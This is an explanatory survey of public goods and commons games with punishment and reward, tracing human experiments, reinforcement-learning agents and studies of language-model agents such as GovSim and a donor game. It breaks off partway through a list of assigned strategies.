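# Punishment and reward among language-model agents in public goods games

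## How a public goods game with punishment and reward works

A public goods game is an experiment in which each member of a group decides how much of their own money to pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the members, including those who paid nothing. Economists have long used the game to study a problem that arises whenever people share something, which is that everyone does well if everyone pays, but each person does even better by letting the others pay. In many versions, members can also spend money to fine or reward one another after seeing who paid what. Since 2024, researchers have run these versions with software agents built on large language models instead of people, to learn whether agents that share a resource will pay to get one another to contribute.

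### Language models as players

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in code that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the harness. In each round of a public goods game, the harness gives the model a prompt containing the rules and the record of earlier rounds, reads the model's decision and works out everyone's earnings. The model itself doesn't change between rounds, so an agent can respond to cheating in round 5 by giving less in round 6 only because the prompt for round 6 contains the record of round 5.

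Prompts differ between experiments, and the differences can matter. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed each agent its own last five rounds, including the reasons it had given, and an anonymous record of what everyone else had done. They reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so "Agent 3" in one round was usually a different agent in the next. The agents could not talk to one another. The prompts set no goal, such as earning as much as possible or helping the group. The prompt for choosing a group asked the model to "reason deeply about the best strategy" without specifying what the strategy should achieve.

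Researchers in this field sort language models into standard models, which start answering immediately, and reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought first. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes the usual training method, in which developers start with a small set of worked solutions, then use reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. Some reasoning models also have a setting for how much they think before answering.

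Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had every model write a reason before its decision, so their standard models did some written reasoning too. Reasoning models differ from standard models in how they were trained. But a reasoning model from one company also differs from another company's standard model in size, data and much else, so a gap in behaviour between them does not by itself show that the reasoning training caused it.

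### Paying into the pot

Suppose a group has N members and each receives an endowment of e tokens. (A token here is a unit of game money. In writing about language models the same word usually means a chunk of text.) Member i contributes cᵢ tokens and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the total by α and divides it equally, so member i earns

(e − cᵢ) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N, where 1 < α < N.

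The two limits on α create the conflict. A member gets back α/N tokens for each token it contributes, an amount called the marginal per-capita return. Because α is smaller than N, this is less than one token, so contributing loses the member money whatever the others do. Because α is larger than 1, the same token adds more to the group's earnings than it costs. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) express both effects as derivatives. Each extra token contributed changes the member's own payoff by −1 + α/N, which is negative, and the group's total by −1 + α, which is positive.

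A player who cares only about its own earnings therefore does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. If all players are like this, nobody contributes. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Yet every player ends up worse off than if all had contributed fully.

For example, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used groups of seven, with e = 20 and α = 1.6. The marginal per-capita return is 1.6/7, or about 0.23, so a member loses about 0.77 of every token it contributes. Each member also gets 20 more tokens for a second stage and keeps any it does not spend. If all seven contribute everything and keep their second-stage tokens, each ends with 52, of which 32 come from the pot. If none contributes, each ends with 40.

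If one member keeps its 20 tokens while the other six contribute all of theirs, the pot holds 120 and each share comes to 27.43. Economists use the term free-rider for a member who contributes little or nothing and still takes a share. The free-rider here ends up with 67.43 tokens, which is its share plus the 20 it kept and the 20 from the second stage. The six contributors have 47.43 each. Compared with a round in which everyone contributes everything, the free-rider gains 15.43 tokens, each contributor loses 4.57, and the group as a whole loses 12. In practice, contributions are seldom all or nothing, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count anyone who contributes 5 tokens or fewer as a free-rider and anyone who contributes 15 or more as a high contributor.

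### Fines and rewards

In the second stage the members see who contributed what, and each may spend its 20 further tokens on sanctions, meaning punishments or rewards for what the others did. One token buys either a punishment that takes 3 tokens from another member or a reward that gives another member 1. A member's second-stage earnings are therefore

20 − tokens spent + reward tokens received − 3 × punishment tokens received.

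If each of the six contributors spends one token on punishing the free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 and ends with 49.43. It would have done better to contribute and take its 52. If only five of them punish, it loses 15 and ends with 52.43, so free-riding still pays, by less than half a token. Here is the whole example in one place:

| Situation | Free-rider | Contributor who punishes | Contributor who does not | Group total |
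|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute | – | – | 52 | 364 |
| Nobody contributes | 40 | – | – | 280 |
| One free-rider, no punishment | 67.43 | – | 47.43 | 352 |
| One free-rider, five punishment tokens | 52.43 | 46.43 | 47.43 | 332 |
| One free-rider, six punishment tokens | 49.43 | 46.43 | – | 328 |

The three-to-one ratio matters for both deterrence and fairness. If a token removed only one token from its target, the group would need 16 of them to make free-riding unprofitable. Before any punishment, the free-rider is 20 tokens ahead of each contributor. A token that costs the punisher 1 and the target 3 narrows the gap between them by 2, but at one to one the gap would stay the same. A player who resents earning less than a free-rider therefore has a reason to punish at three to one that it lacks at one to one. When Nikiforakis and Normann (2005) varied the ratio among people in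 *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, contributions rose over time only where a token removed three or more.

Each token spent on punishment destroys four, the punisher's one and the target's three, and nobody receives any of them. Six punishment tokens therefore destroy 24, twice what the group lost to the free-riding, so in a single round the group would do better not to punish. Punishment benefits the group only if it changes later behavior. Two rounds of full contribution, in place of two more rounds with a free-rider, make up the loss. The group loses least when the threat of punishment is so credible that nobody has to carry it out.

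A reward only moves tokens from one member to another. Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, call it a zero-sum transfer. If all seven members reward one another equally, each still ends up with 52 tokens, the same as without rewards. Rewards can still give members a reason to contribute, provided they go only to those who do. To outweigh the 15.43 tokens a member gains by free-riding, each of the other six would have to promise it 3 tokens for contributing, since 2 each would come to only 12. Giving every member this incentive would require each to hand out 18 of its 20 tokens in every round. Gürerk (2007), in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, points out that a group must keep paying rewards for as long as its members behave well, but needs punishment only when someone does not.

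Players can punish or reward anyone, regardless of what that person contributed. A free-rider can fine a contributor, perhaps in revenge for an earlier fine. Economists use the term "antisocial punishment" for punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It costs the group the same four tokens and, if anything, discourages contributing.

### Who pays for the punishing?

The table contains a second dilemma. When five of the six contributors punish the free-rider, each of the five ends the round with 46.43 tokens. The sixth, who contributed just as much but left the punishing to the others, ends with 47.43. This second-order free-riding saves the sixth member one token. Here it also means that the original free-riding remains profitable, because it would take six punishment tokens to make it unprofitable.

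Gürerk describes punishment as a second-order public good. If the free-rider reforms, each of the other members earns 4.57 more in every later round, including those who spent nothing on punishment. A member who paid for all six tokens alone would have a net gain after two such rounds, but would gain more if somebody else paid.

One answer would be to punish the members who do not punish, which *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* examines. The design of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues makes this difficult. All members choose their sanctions simultaneously. The next round's prompts list how many punishment tokens each agent assigned and received, but not who punished whom. By then the harness has also reshuffled the labels, so an agent can see that someone did not punish but cannot tell who it was.

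The same problem is worse with rewards. If every other member hands out 18 tokens a round, a member who contributes, collects its own 18 and gives nothing back ends with 70 tokens.

Among purely selfish players, the second stage should make no difference. Fehr and Gächter show this by reasoning backwards from the final round, which everyone knows is the last. Punishing in that round costs a token and can bring no later benefit, so nobody punishes. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody contributes in that round either. Nothing players do in the round before can change this outcome, so the same reasoning applies to that round and to every earlier one. A player could still threaten to punish, but Nikiforakis and Normann call such threats non-credible because a selfish player would not carry them out.

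Human subjects do punish, and they contribute more when others can punish them. The prediction that a selfish player will contribute 0 and spend 0 on sanctions is still a useful baseline for language-model agents. If an agent spends anything on sanctions, that needs some other explanation, such as a regard for fairness learned in training or an expectation that the others will respond in later rounds.

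### Choosing whether to live under sanctions

In the game described so far, all members play under the same rules. Gürerk, with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, added a choice at the start of each round. Each member joins either a sanctioning institution, whose members may punish and reward only one another, or a sanction-free institution, where no one may do either. Members play only with others in their institution, and each institution has its own pot. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used this design with language models and ran it for fifteen rounds.

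Gürerk gave the 20 second-stage tokens to members of both institutions so that nobody would join the sanctioning one just to collect them. In the sample records in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' prompts, an agent in the sanction-free group also receives 20.

N now stands for the size of the institution, which changes as members come and go. The multiplier stays at 1.6, so full contribution still earns each member 32 from the pot in any group of two or more. The marginal per-capita return falls from 0.8 in a pair to 0.4 in a group of four and 0.23 in a group of seven. The gain from withholding a full endowment therefore rises from 4 tokens to 12 and then to 15.43. This makes it harder to sustain cooperation by goodwill alone in an institution that everyone joins, although there are also more members to share the cost of fines.

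A player that expects everyone to be selfish has no reason to prefer either institution, because it will earn 40 in both. If it expects some members to punish, the sanctioning institution offers the prospect of higher contributions, but also the risk of fines and perhaps low earnings in the early rounds, while punishment is still bringing free-riders into line. Neither institution can refuse new members, so free-riders can leave a group where nobody contributes and join one where contributions are high. Contributions there stay high only if enough members keep paying to discipline newcomers. Gürerk took this to be a serious reason to doubt that sanctioning institutions would win such a contest, though they did win among people.

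A language model's choice of group gives researchers a measurement that its contributions alone do not. Two models may contribute equally well when threatened with fines but differ in whether they choose to join the group that imposes them.

### How a commons game differs

Some experiments with language-model agents instead use a commons game, in which members draw on a shared resource that regrows unless they overuse it. *Egoistic punishment outcompetes altruistic punishment in the spatial public goods game* gives fisheries, forests and clean water as examples. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the public goods game as the inverse problem, because its members contribute to a shared resource rather than extract from it.

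Public goods games and commons games involve much the same conflict between self-interest and the group's interest, but results from one do not automatically carry over to the other. The selfish act is to contribute nothing in a public goods game and to take more in a commons game, so an agent that tends to choose small numbers, for whatever reason, would look selfish in the first and restrained in the second.

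Damage to a commons can also carry over from one round to the next. Members who empty a fishing ground in round 3 may have nothing left to manage, whereas a group that contributes nothing in round 3 of a public goods game receives fresh endowments in round 4, and its members can still earn 52 each. Members of a commons must also judge how much the resource can bear, and they can ruin it by judging badly even if none of them means to cheat. Players in a public goods game don't have to make this judgment, because full contribution is always best for the group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which smaller language models kept depleting a shared resource despite good intentions.

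## Before 2024: what people and reinforcement-learning agents did

Researchers who put language models into these games usually compare them with people, and sometimes with older reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. People paid to fine free-riders even when they had nothing to gain, although in some cities they also fined contributors and the fines did no good. The older agents had no initial tendency to punish. They learned to do it either because it increased their rewards in the game or because their designers gave them an incentive.

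### Contributions with and without fines

Most later work starts from the experiment that Fehr and Gächter ran at the University of Zurich in 1996. Their 112 students played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per period and a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. Everyone played ten periods with punishment and ten without, some starting with punishment and others without it. Each punishment point took away a tenth of what the target had earned in the first stage, and the price rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten, so the fines did not follow the three-to-one rule.

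In groups that kept the same members, contributions averaged 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. By the last period, the average without punishment had fallen to 3.2 tokens, and 53 percent of members contributed nothing. With punishment, the average had risen to 18.2 tokens, and 82.5 percent of members contributed everything they had.

Other sessions reshuffled the groups every period, so a punisher was very unlikely to meet the same free-rider again. If the free-rider then contributed more, almost all the benefit went to strangers. People still punished, and contributions averaged 11.5 tokens with punishment and 3.7 without.

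In the sessions that began without punishment, contributions also jumped in the first period that allowed it, before anyone had paid a fine. Members evidently expected others to punish. In the stable groups, 89 percent of those fined for holding back tokens gave more in the next period, by 4.6 tokens on average.

Fehr and Gächter thought players punished out of anger. In a questionnaire, they asked 33 people who had not played to imagine that they and two others had each contributed 14 to 18 tokens, and that they then ran into the fourth member, who had contributed 2. Respondents rated their anger at 5.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.8 when the three had contributed only 3 to 7 tokens each. Because the situation was hypothetical, these ratings make the explanation plausible but don't establish that anger drove the fines in the laboratory.

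In the first period, groups earned roughly 40 percent less with punishment than without it. Stable groups earned more with punishment from period 4 onward, but reshuffled groups did so only in the last two of the ten periods. Researchers who stopped the experiment after three periods would have concluded that punishment makes groups poorer.

### Where people fined the contributors

Zurich turned out to be a favorable place to run this experiment. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) repeated it with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, using stable groups of four and fines at the three-to-one rate. With punishment, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens in Athens to 18.0 in Boston. Without it, they ranged only from 4.9 in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen.

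The 16 cities differed only slightly in how harshly people punished those who gave less than they did, but widely in antisocial punishment, which in some cities was as harsh as the punishment of free-riders. Groups contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90).

A few of the averages show how much this matters:

| City | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment |
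|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Herrmann and colleagues found that punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, at least at a weak level of statistical significance, and found no significant change in the other five. The claim that punishment makes people cooperate is too simple a benchmark for an artificial agent, because a group of language models that fined one another without raising contributions would resemble some human groups quite closely.

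In most of the cities, revenge is the most likely reason that members paid to fine contributors. Members who had received fines in one period did more antisocial punishing in the next. They could not know who had fined them, but contributors were a reasonable guess, since they do most of the punishing of free-riders. Some members may also have wanted to finish ahead of everyone else, or disliked people whose generosity made them look bad.

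Antisocial punishment was also heavier in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. This correlation is based on 16 student samples and has many possible causes. The link between antisocial punishment and low contributions is better supported, because it also holds when Herrmann and colleagues compare groups within the same city.

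### Moving to the group with sanctions

In both of these experiments the subjects had to live with whatever rules the experimenters set. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let them choose, in the 2006 experiment whose endowments, multiplier and prices Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later copied. Seven groups of 12 people played it for 30 rounds. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, give the original figures alongside those of their own replication:

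| Institution, 2006 experiment | Round | Share choosing it | Mean contribution | Mean earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioning | First | 36.9% | 12.96 | 39.20 |
| Sanction-free | First | 63.1% | 7.17 | 44.30 |
| Sanctioning | Last | 92.9% | 19.29 | 51.39 |
| Sanction-free | Last | 7.1% | 3.21 | 41.93 |

Most people began by avoiding the institution with fines, and at first they were right to, because its members contributed more but earned less. The loss from early fines can be calculated from the table. Without fines, first-round contributions of 12.96 tokens would have left each member of the sanctioning institution with about 47.8 tokens (rewards cancel out), but they ended with 39.2. Fines therefore destroyed about 8.6 tokens per member, the loss that slightly more than two punishment tokens each would cause. The same calculation gives a loss of 0.2 tokens in the last round, when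 hardly anyone was fining anyone and contributions were almost at the maximum.

Only about 22 percent of the high contributors in the sanctioning institution punished, so second-order free-riding was common among people, but it did not prevent cooperation. Participants punished more often than they rewarded, by a ratio of 1.66 according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who use this experiment as their human benchmark.

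The original experiment had only seven groups, all in one laboratory, which is a small sample for a benchmark. Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European countries, using the original software and instructions. Before collecting data, they set three conditions for the last round: a large majority would choose the sanctioning institution, its members would contribute more than people outside it, and they would also earn more. Five of the seven laboratories met all three. In Oxford, only 64 percent of participants ended up in the sanctioning institution, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than people outside it.

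Contributions in Warsaw were high, at 18.0 tokens, so low cooperation cannot explain the weak earnings there. The calculation used above for the original experiment suggests that fines reduced them. In the last round, when fines could no longer influence later rounds, they still cost the average member about 5 tokens in Warsaw and 6 in Oxford, compared with 2 or less in each of the other five laboratories.

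The early reluctance to join the sanctioning institution did not recur. In every laboratory, more than half of the participants chose sanctions in the first round, from 53 percent in Warsaw to 69 percent in Valencia. The robust finding is which institution people choose after seeing how both fare. Neither choice in round 1 makes a language model less like a human.

### Voting for the carrot

The sanctioning institution in the 2006 experiment combined rewards with fines that were three times as powerful, so anyone who joined for the rewards got the fines as well. People's decisions to join therefore don't show that they like punishment once they have seen it work. *Choosing the carrot or the stick?* (Sutter, Haigner and Kocher, 2008) separated rewards from punishment and made them equally powerful. Groups of four students in Innsbruck voted, before playing ten periods, on whether to have rewards,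 punishment or neither. Voters paid a small fee and had to agree unanimously, so some groups went through dozens of ballots.

When each token spent on reward or punishment changed the recipient's earnings by 3, rewards were in place in 17 of the 20 groups, neither option in three, and punishment in none. When each token changed earnings by only 1, 25 of 40 groups had neither, ten had rewards and five had punishment. The version published in 2010, *Choosing the Carrot or the Stick?*, still concludes that groups usually vote for reward although punishment sustains cooperation better.

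Groups probably voted for rewards partly because rewards paid best. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient three, so rewarding created wealth, unlike in the experiments of Gürerk and his colleagues, where the rate was one to one. If all four members gave each other one-token rewards, each would spend 3 tokens and receive 9, a profit of 6 per period regardless of contributions. In groups with imposed rules at this rate, contributions were similar under punishment (12.1 tokens) and reward (11.2), and both were well above the 6.5 in groups with neither. But members earned 29.4 tokens per period with rewards, compared with 24.8 with punishment and 23.9 with neither.

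Sutter and colleagues also found that rules seemed to work better when a group had chosen them. With the weak, one-to-one fines, groups that got punishment through the voting procedure contributed 16.1 tokens on average, while groups that had it imposed contributed 8.8. They attribute the difference to having a say. That may be right, but only five groups got punishment through the procedure, and one of them got it by random draw because none of its members voted. People who agree to be fined may also have been more cooperative to begin with.

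These votes may not count for much against the migration to sanctions in the 2006 experiment, because the groups voted once, before playing, whereas Gürerk's subjects could change their minds 29 times after seeing the earnings of both sides. But people who have tried both systems don't always choose fines. Sutter and colleagues describe an experiment by Botelho and others (2005) in which people played both with and without punishment and then chose the rules for one final round with higher stakes. Almost no group chose punishment. These results suggest that people will accept fines when these come with higher earnings, but prefer to avoid them when they can earn as much another way.

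The votes were also a test of a theory that will matter for artificial agents. Economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike inequality in both directions. In their model a player with earnings πᵢ in a group of n has the utility

Uᵢ = πᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other members. The weight αᵢ measures how much the player minds being behind, roughly envy, and βᵢ how much it minds being ahead, roughly guilt. (This α has nothing to do with the multiplier of the pot.) Envy accounts for the punishing, and the model also predicts that cooperative people will vote for strong fines. At three to one none of the Innsbruck groups adopted them. A rival model, in which people care about the group's total earnings and about its poorest member, predicted the votes for reward much better.

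### Agents that learn to punish by trial and error

In deep multi-agent reinforcement learning, a researcher places several neural networks in a simple video game. Each network controls a character that sees the area around it and picks one of a handful of actions, such as stepping forward, turning or firing a beam. Some events earn points, but the researcher doesn't tell the networks the rules or what the beam is for. The networks act more or less at random at first, and training makes the actions that tended to precede points more likely.

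Agents usually punish by firing the beam. In some games a hit removes the target from play for a while, and in others the target loses points. An agent learns to fire only if firing tends to be followed by more points for that agent. The second-order dilemma therefore returns, because the benefits of punishing an overharvester arrive late and go to everyone, so training does little to reinforce punishment by any individual agent.

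Julien Perolat and colleagues (2017) studied a commons game of this kind in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Twelve agents gathered apples. The apples grew back faster when more were left nearby, and never grew back on a patch the agents had stripped bare. Agents could also fire a beam that took any agent it hit out of the game for 25 steps and earned the shooter nothing. The researchers measured the total harvest, how equally the agents shared it, how long the apples lasted in each game, and how much time agents spent out of play.

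Early in training, the agents gathered too poorly to deplete the apples. As they improved, they stripped the orchard and everyone's harvest collapsed. Later they learned to shoot one another with a beam, which left fewer agents gathering at any moment, so the apples lasted longer. The agents had discovered that shooting was useful, but their behavior was closer to defending a territory than to enforcing a norm, because shooting a restrained neighbor removed a competitor just as well as shooting a greedy one.

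Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018) instead gave their agents a motive to punish. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, they added the two Fehr–Schmidt terms to their agents' training reward. The terms compared running averages of recent points, because the agents earned points at different times. When an agent hit another with the beam, the shooter lost 1 point and the target lost 50. An ordinary agent loses points immediately by doing this and only may gain later. If the target is well ahead, though, an envious agent's reward rises immediately, so training can reinforce the behavior.

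They measured the group's total points in two games for five players. One was an apple commons, where a single envious agent could keep the harvest sustainable by fining others who took too much. The other resembled a public goods game, in which apples grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earned no points. Guilt helped more than envy in this second game, because agents that disliked being ahead cleaned the river. So an agent whose motive makes it a good enforcer in a commons may not be the one that contributes to a public good.

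Raphael Köster and colleagues (2022) studied how agents learn to enforce a rule in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents foraged for berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted with a delay, so agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. In some runs the poisonous berry was also taboo. Eating it left a mark that other agents could see, and they earned points for zapping a marked agent. Agents learned to avoid the poison better with the taboo, since the zap came much sooner after eating than the illness did. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, raised the group's total points further. It gave agents more practice at spotting and punishing violations, and this skill carried over to the taboo on the poisonous berry. The designers again built in the desire to punish, and they also chose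 the rules.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2023), Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues did not fix in advance which behavior the agents should punish. Every agent could see all the sanctions given. Each one trained a classifier, a small network that predicts from the public record whether the group would approve or disapprove of a given behavior, and received extra points for punishing in line with that prediction. The behavior that a group came to punish depended on chance events in its history. The researchers measured whether shared patterns of punishment emerged and whether they raised the group's earnings. Such patterns did emerge, and they often helped the agents coordinate and deal with free-riders, though rewarding agents for punishing whatever others punish can also help a useless rule persist.

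This is close to the definition of a norm in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), which several of the same researchers co-wrote. They call a behavior normative when a widespread, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. They accept that such patterns can stabilize bad behavior as well as good.

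In *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*, Anil Yaman and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to simulated groups with essential roles that earned little. Self-interested learners left those roles empty, and the whole group suffered. When members could sanction one another, the sanctions shifted earnings from the selfish roles to the useful ones, and the groups learned to fill all the roles. The researchers measured how members divided up the roles and what the group earned. The sanctions worked partly as rewards, which most of the other experiments with trained agents lack.

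Joel Leibo co-authored all five of these papers, so they are closer to one line of research than to five independent confirmations. They also use different games, and their point totals cannot be compared with the token contributions of the Zurich students. But the people and the trained agents had different starting points. People arrived at the laboratory already disposed to resent free-riders and expecting others to resent them, which is why changing the rules raised contributions at once. The trained agents had to discover the advantage of shooting a rival by chance, or have envy, a taste for enforcement or a wish to conform built into their rewards.

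Language models differ from both people and reinforcement-learning agents. As Leibo and colleagues point out, they learn by imitating human language on a vast scale, so they start the game having learned from much of what people have written about fairness, cheating and revenge, though they may not act on it.

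## 2024 and early 2025: the first language-model agents able to punish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early commons game for language-model agents. Agents could argue with one that took too much, but they could not fine it or punish it in any other way. Over the following year, several groups of researchers added fines, but they usually also told the agents when to impose them or used a different kind of game.

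### A fishery without fines

In GovSim's main scenario, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months.

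If the lake starts full, the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. Taking slightly more each month depletes the lake. If each agent takes 12 tons, 40 remain and grow back to 80. If they all take 12 again, 20 remain and grow back to 40, which isn't enough for everyone to take 12 in the third month.

Piatti and colleagues used the same arithmetic for two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, and ran each scenario five times per model. These were the most successful models:

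| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average total catch per agent (sustainable maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 31.5 |

Eight other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, never lasted the 12 months. Several of them used up the entire resource in the first month. All these models are old, so the figures are a baseline for 2024 and don't show what current models can do.

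Agents overused the shared resource partly out of greed and partly because they misjudged how much they could sustainably take, a mistake that fines would do little to correct. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, without a group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount kept the resource going for four months longer on average.

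GPT-4o groups also had trouble with a selfish member. In one test, four agents shared a fishery for three months before a fifth joined, with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. In some runs the others talked the newcomer into taking less, but they had no way to make overfishing unprofitable if it refused. Later researchers gave agents in this fishery stronger tools. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let them write and vote on binding laws.

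### Fines in a donor game

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let agents spend resources to punish others, but in a game with no common pot. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and meet in pairs every round. One agent, the donor, decides how much to give up, and the other, the recipient, gets twice that amount. In the next round they swap roles and meet other partners. The design is meant to keep agents from repaying one another directly, so generous agents benefit only through indirect reciprocity, in which third parties notice their generosity and give them more.

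The prompt tells the donor what share of its resources the recipient gave away when it was last a donor. It also gives the same information about the agent that received that donation, and so on for up to three steps. Without the longer chain, an agent that gave little to an ungenerous partner would look ungenerous itself, because donors couldn't see how that partner had behaved. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the chain to one step, cooperation among Claude agents increased less.

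After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive and six new ones replace the rest. Each new agent reads the survivors' strategies and scores, then writes its own strategy in one sentence. The process runs for ten generations. The underlying model never changes, so only the strategies evolve. One tenth-generation Claude agent opened with a donation of 62 percent and gave less to recipients who had given under 24 percent. A GPT-4o agent of the same generation opened with 6 percent.

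Vallinder and Hughes then repeated the experiment with an extra option, which allowed a donor to spend x units to destroy 2x of the recipient's. They ran each version five times per model:

| Model | Average resources over ten generations, no fines | Share of encounters with a fine, when allowed | Effect of allowing fines on resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose strongly in three of five runs | 0.06% | Increase |
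| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rose in several runs, then crashed | 14.29% | Large decrease |

Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use costly punishment to do even better. However, Claude agents punished in only 0.06 percent of encounters, or about four times in the 7,200 encounters across five runs (six pairs per round, 12 rounds per game, two games per generation and ten generations per run). If the option to punish helped, it must have worked almost entirely as a threat, which is possible because the prompt warned donors that others might punish them too. The improvement could also be due to chance, because runs of the same model varied widely. In the version without fines, Claude groups succeeded when the first generation gave 50 percent or more on average, and failed when it gave 44 or 47 percent. The evidence that fines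 harmed Gemini groups is stronger, because Gemini agents used them in about one encounter in seven and each fine destroyed three units for every one the punisher spent.

Selection may also not be the reason Claude agents became more generous. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often wrote less generous ones. A model might drift in one direction whenever it rewrites a strategy, regardless of the scores. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the same problem in a different game by adding a comparison condition without selection.

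*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) objects on more theoretical grounds that cooperation is not an equilibrium in the donor game, because the game has a fixed last round. The backward reasoning from the first section applies here, but only to players who know when the game will end, and Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents this.

### Why a donor game is not a public goods game

A donor who dislikes how a recipient has behaved can give it nothing, which punishes only that recipient and saves the donor money. A member of a public goods game cannot do this, because withholding a contribution hurts the other contributors as much as the free-rider. Fines are useful in a public goods game because they can single out one person. Claude agents could already punish a single recipient for free by giving it nothing, so their about four fines provide very little evidence about whether they would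 pay to punish a free-rider in a group.

Second-order free-riding also takes a different form, because each recipient meets only one donor per round and no other agent can punish that recipient until a later round.

Finally, donor-game resources carry over between rounds and grow. If all agents always gave everything they had, their average resources would grow from 10 units to 30,720 in 12 rounds, so an early fine can destroy far more future wealth than the amount fined. In the public goods games described earlier, members receive new tokens every round, so a group can recover from a few expensive rounds of punishment.

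### Punishing those who do not punish

If a group leaves the fining to a few members, one remedy is to fine the others for not helping. The objection is that someone must then pay to fine them, someone else must fine anyone who fails to do that, and so on without end.

In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain why the costs shrink at each step. If almost everyone contributes and punishes, a fine for not contributing is needed only when someone makes a mistake. A fine for not punishing is needed only when one member mistakenly fails to contribute and another mistakenly fails to punish them. People who don't fine non-punishers therefore save very little.

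In Henrich and Boyd's model, people mostly copy whoever earns the most, but they also put some weight, between 0 and 1, on copying the majority. Without punishment, contributing survives only if this weight is above 0.5, which they consider unrealistically high. With punishment already common, the weight needed to keep it common is approximately

error rate × (cost to the punisher / loss to the target).

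With an error rate of 5 percent and three-to-one fines, that is less than 0.02, so a slight tendency to conform is enough to keep people punishing. The calculation assumes that most people already punish, and doesn't explain how punishment becomes common in a group.

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami looked for this kind of enforcement among GPT-4 agents in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024), published a few months before Vallinder and Hughes's paper. Each agent could take a test for about 50 points or cheat for about 30 more. In the discussion that followed, any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. The prompts assigned each agent a level of vengefulness and a level of boldness, and agents with high levels of both traits punished the most.

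In two of the ten runs with such agents, almost everyone cheated, and other agents fined the few who punished cheating, judging that they were disrupting order. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a type of metanorm, a norm about how to enforce norms. Because it protects cheats, it is the reverse of punishing people who fail to punish. The anthropologist Robert Boyd (Henrich's co-author) and Peter Richerson had already shown mathematically in 1992 that punishment can stabilize almost any behavior in a group.

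### Strategies assigned in advance

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested strategies based on Boyd and Richerson's model directly. Their agents, running on Llama-3-70B, went out to eat in groups of four and split the bill. Ordering the budget meal counted as cooperating and ordering the premium meal as defecting, since the others would pay for most of it. The prompt gave each agent one of four strategies:

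- A Cooperator-Punisher cooperates and punishes defectors.
- An Easy-Going Cooperator cooperates but never punishes.
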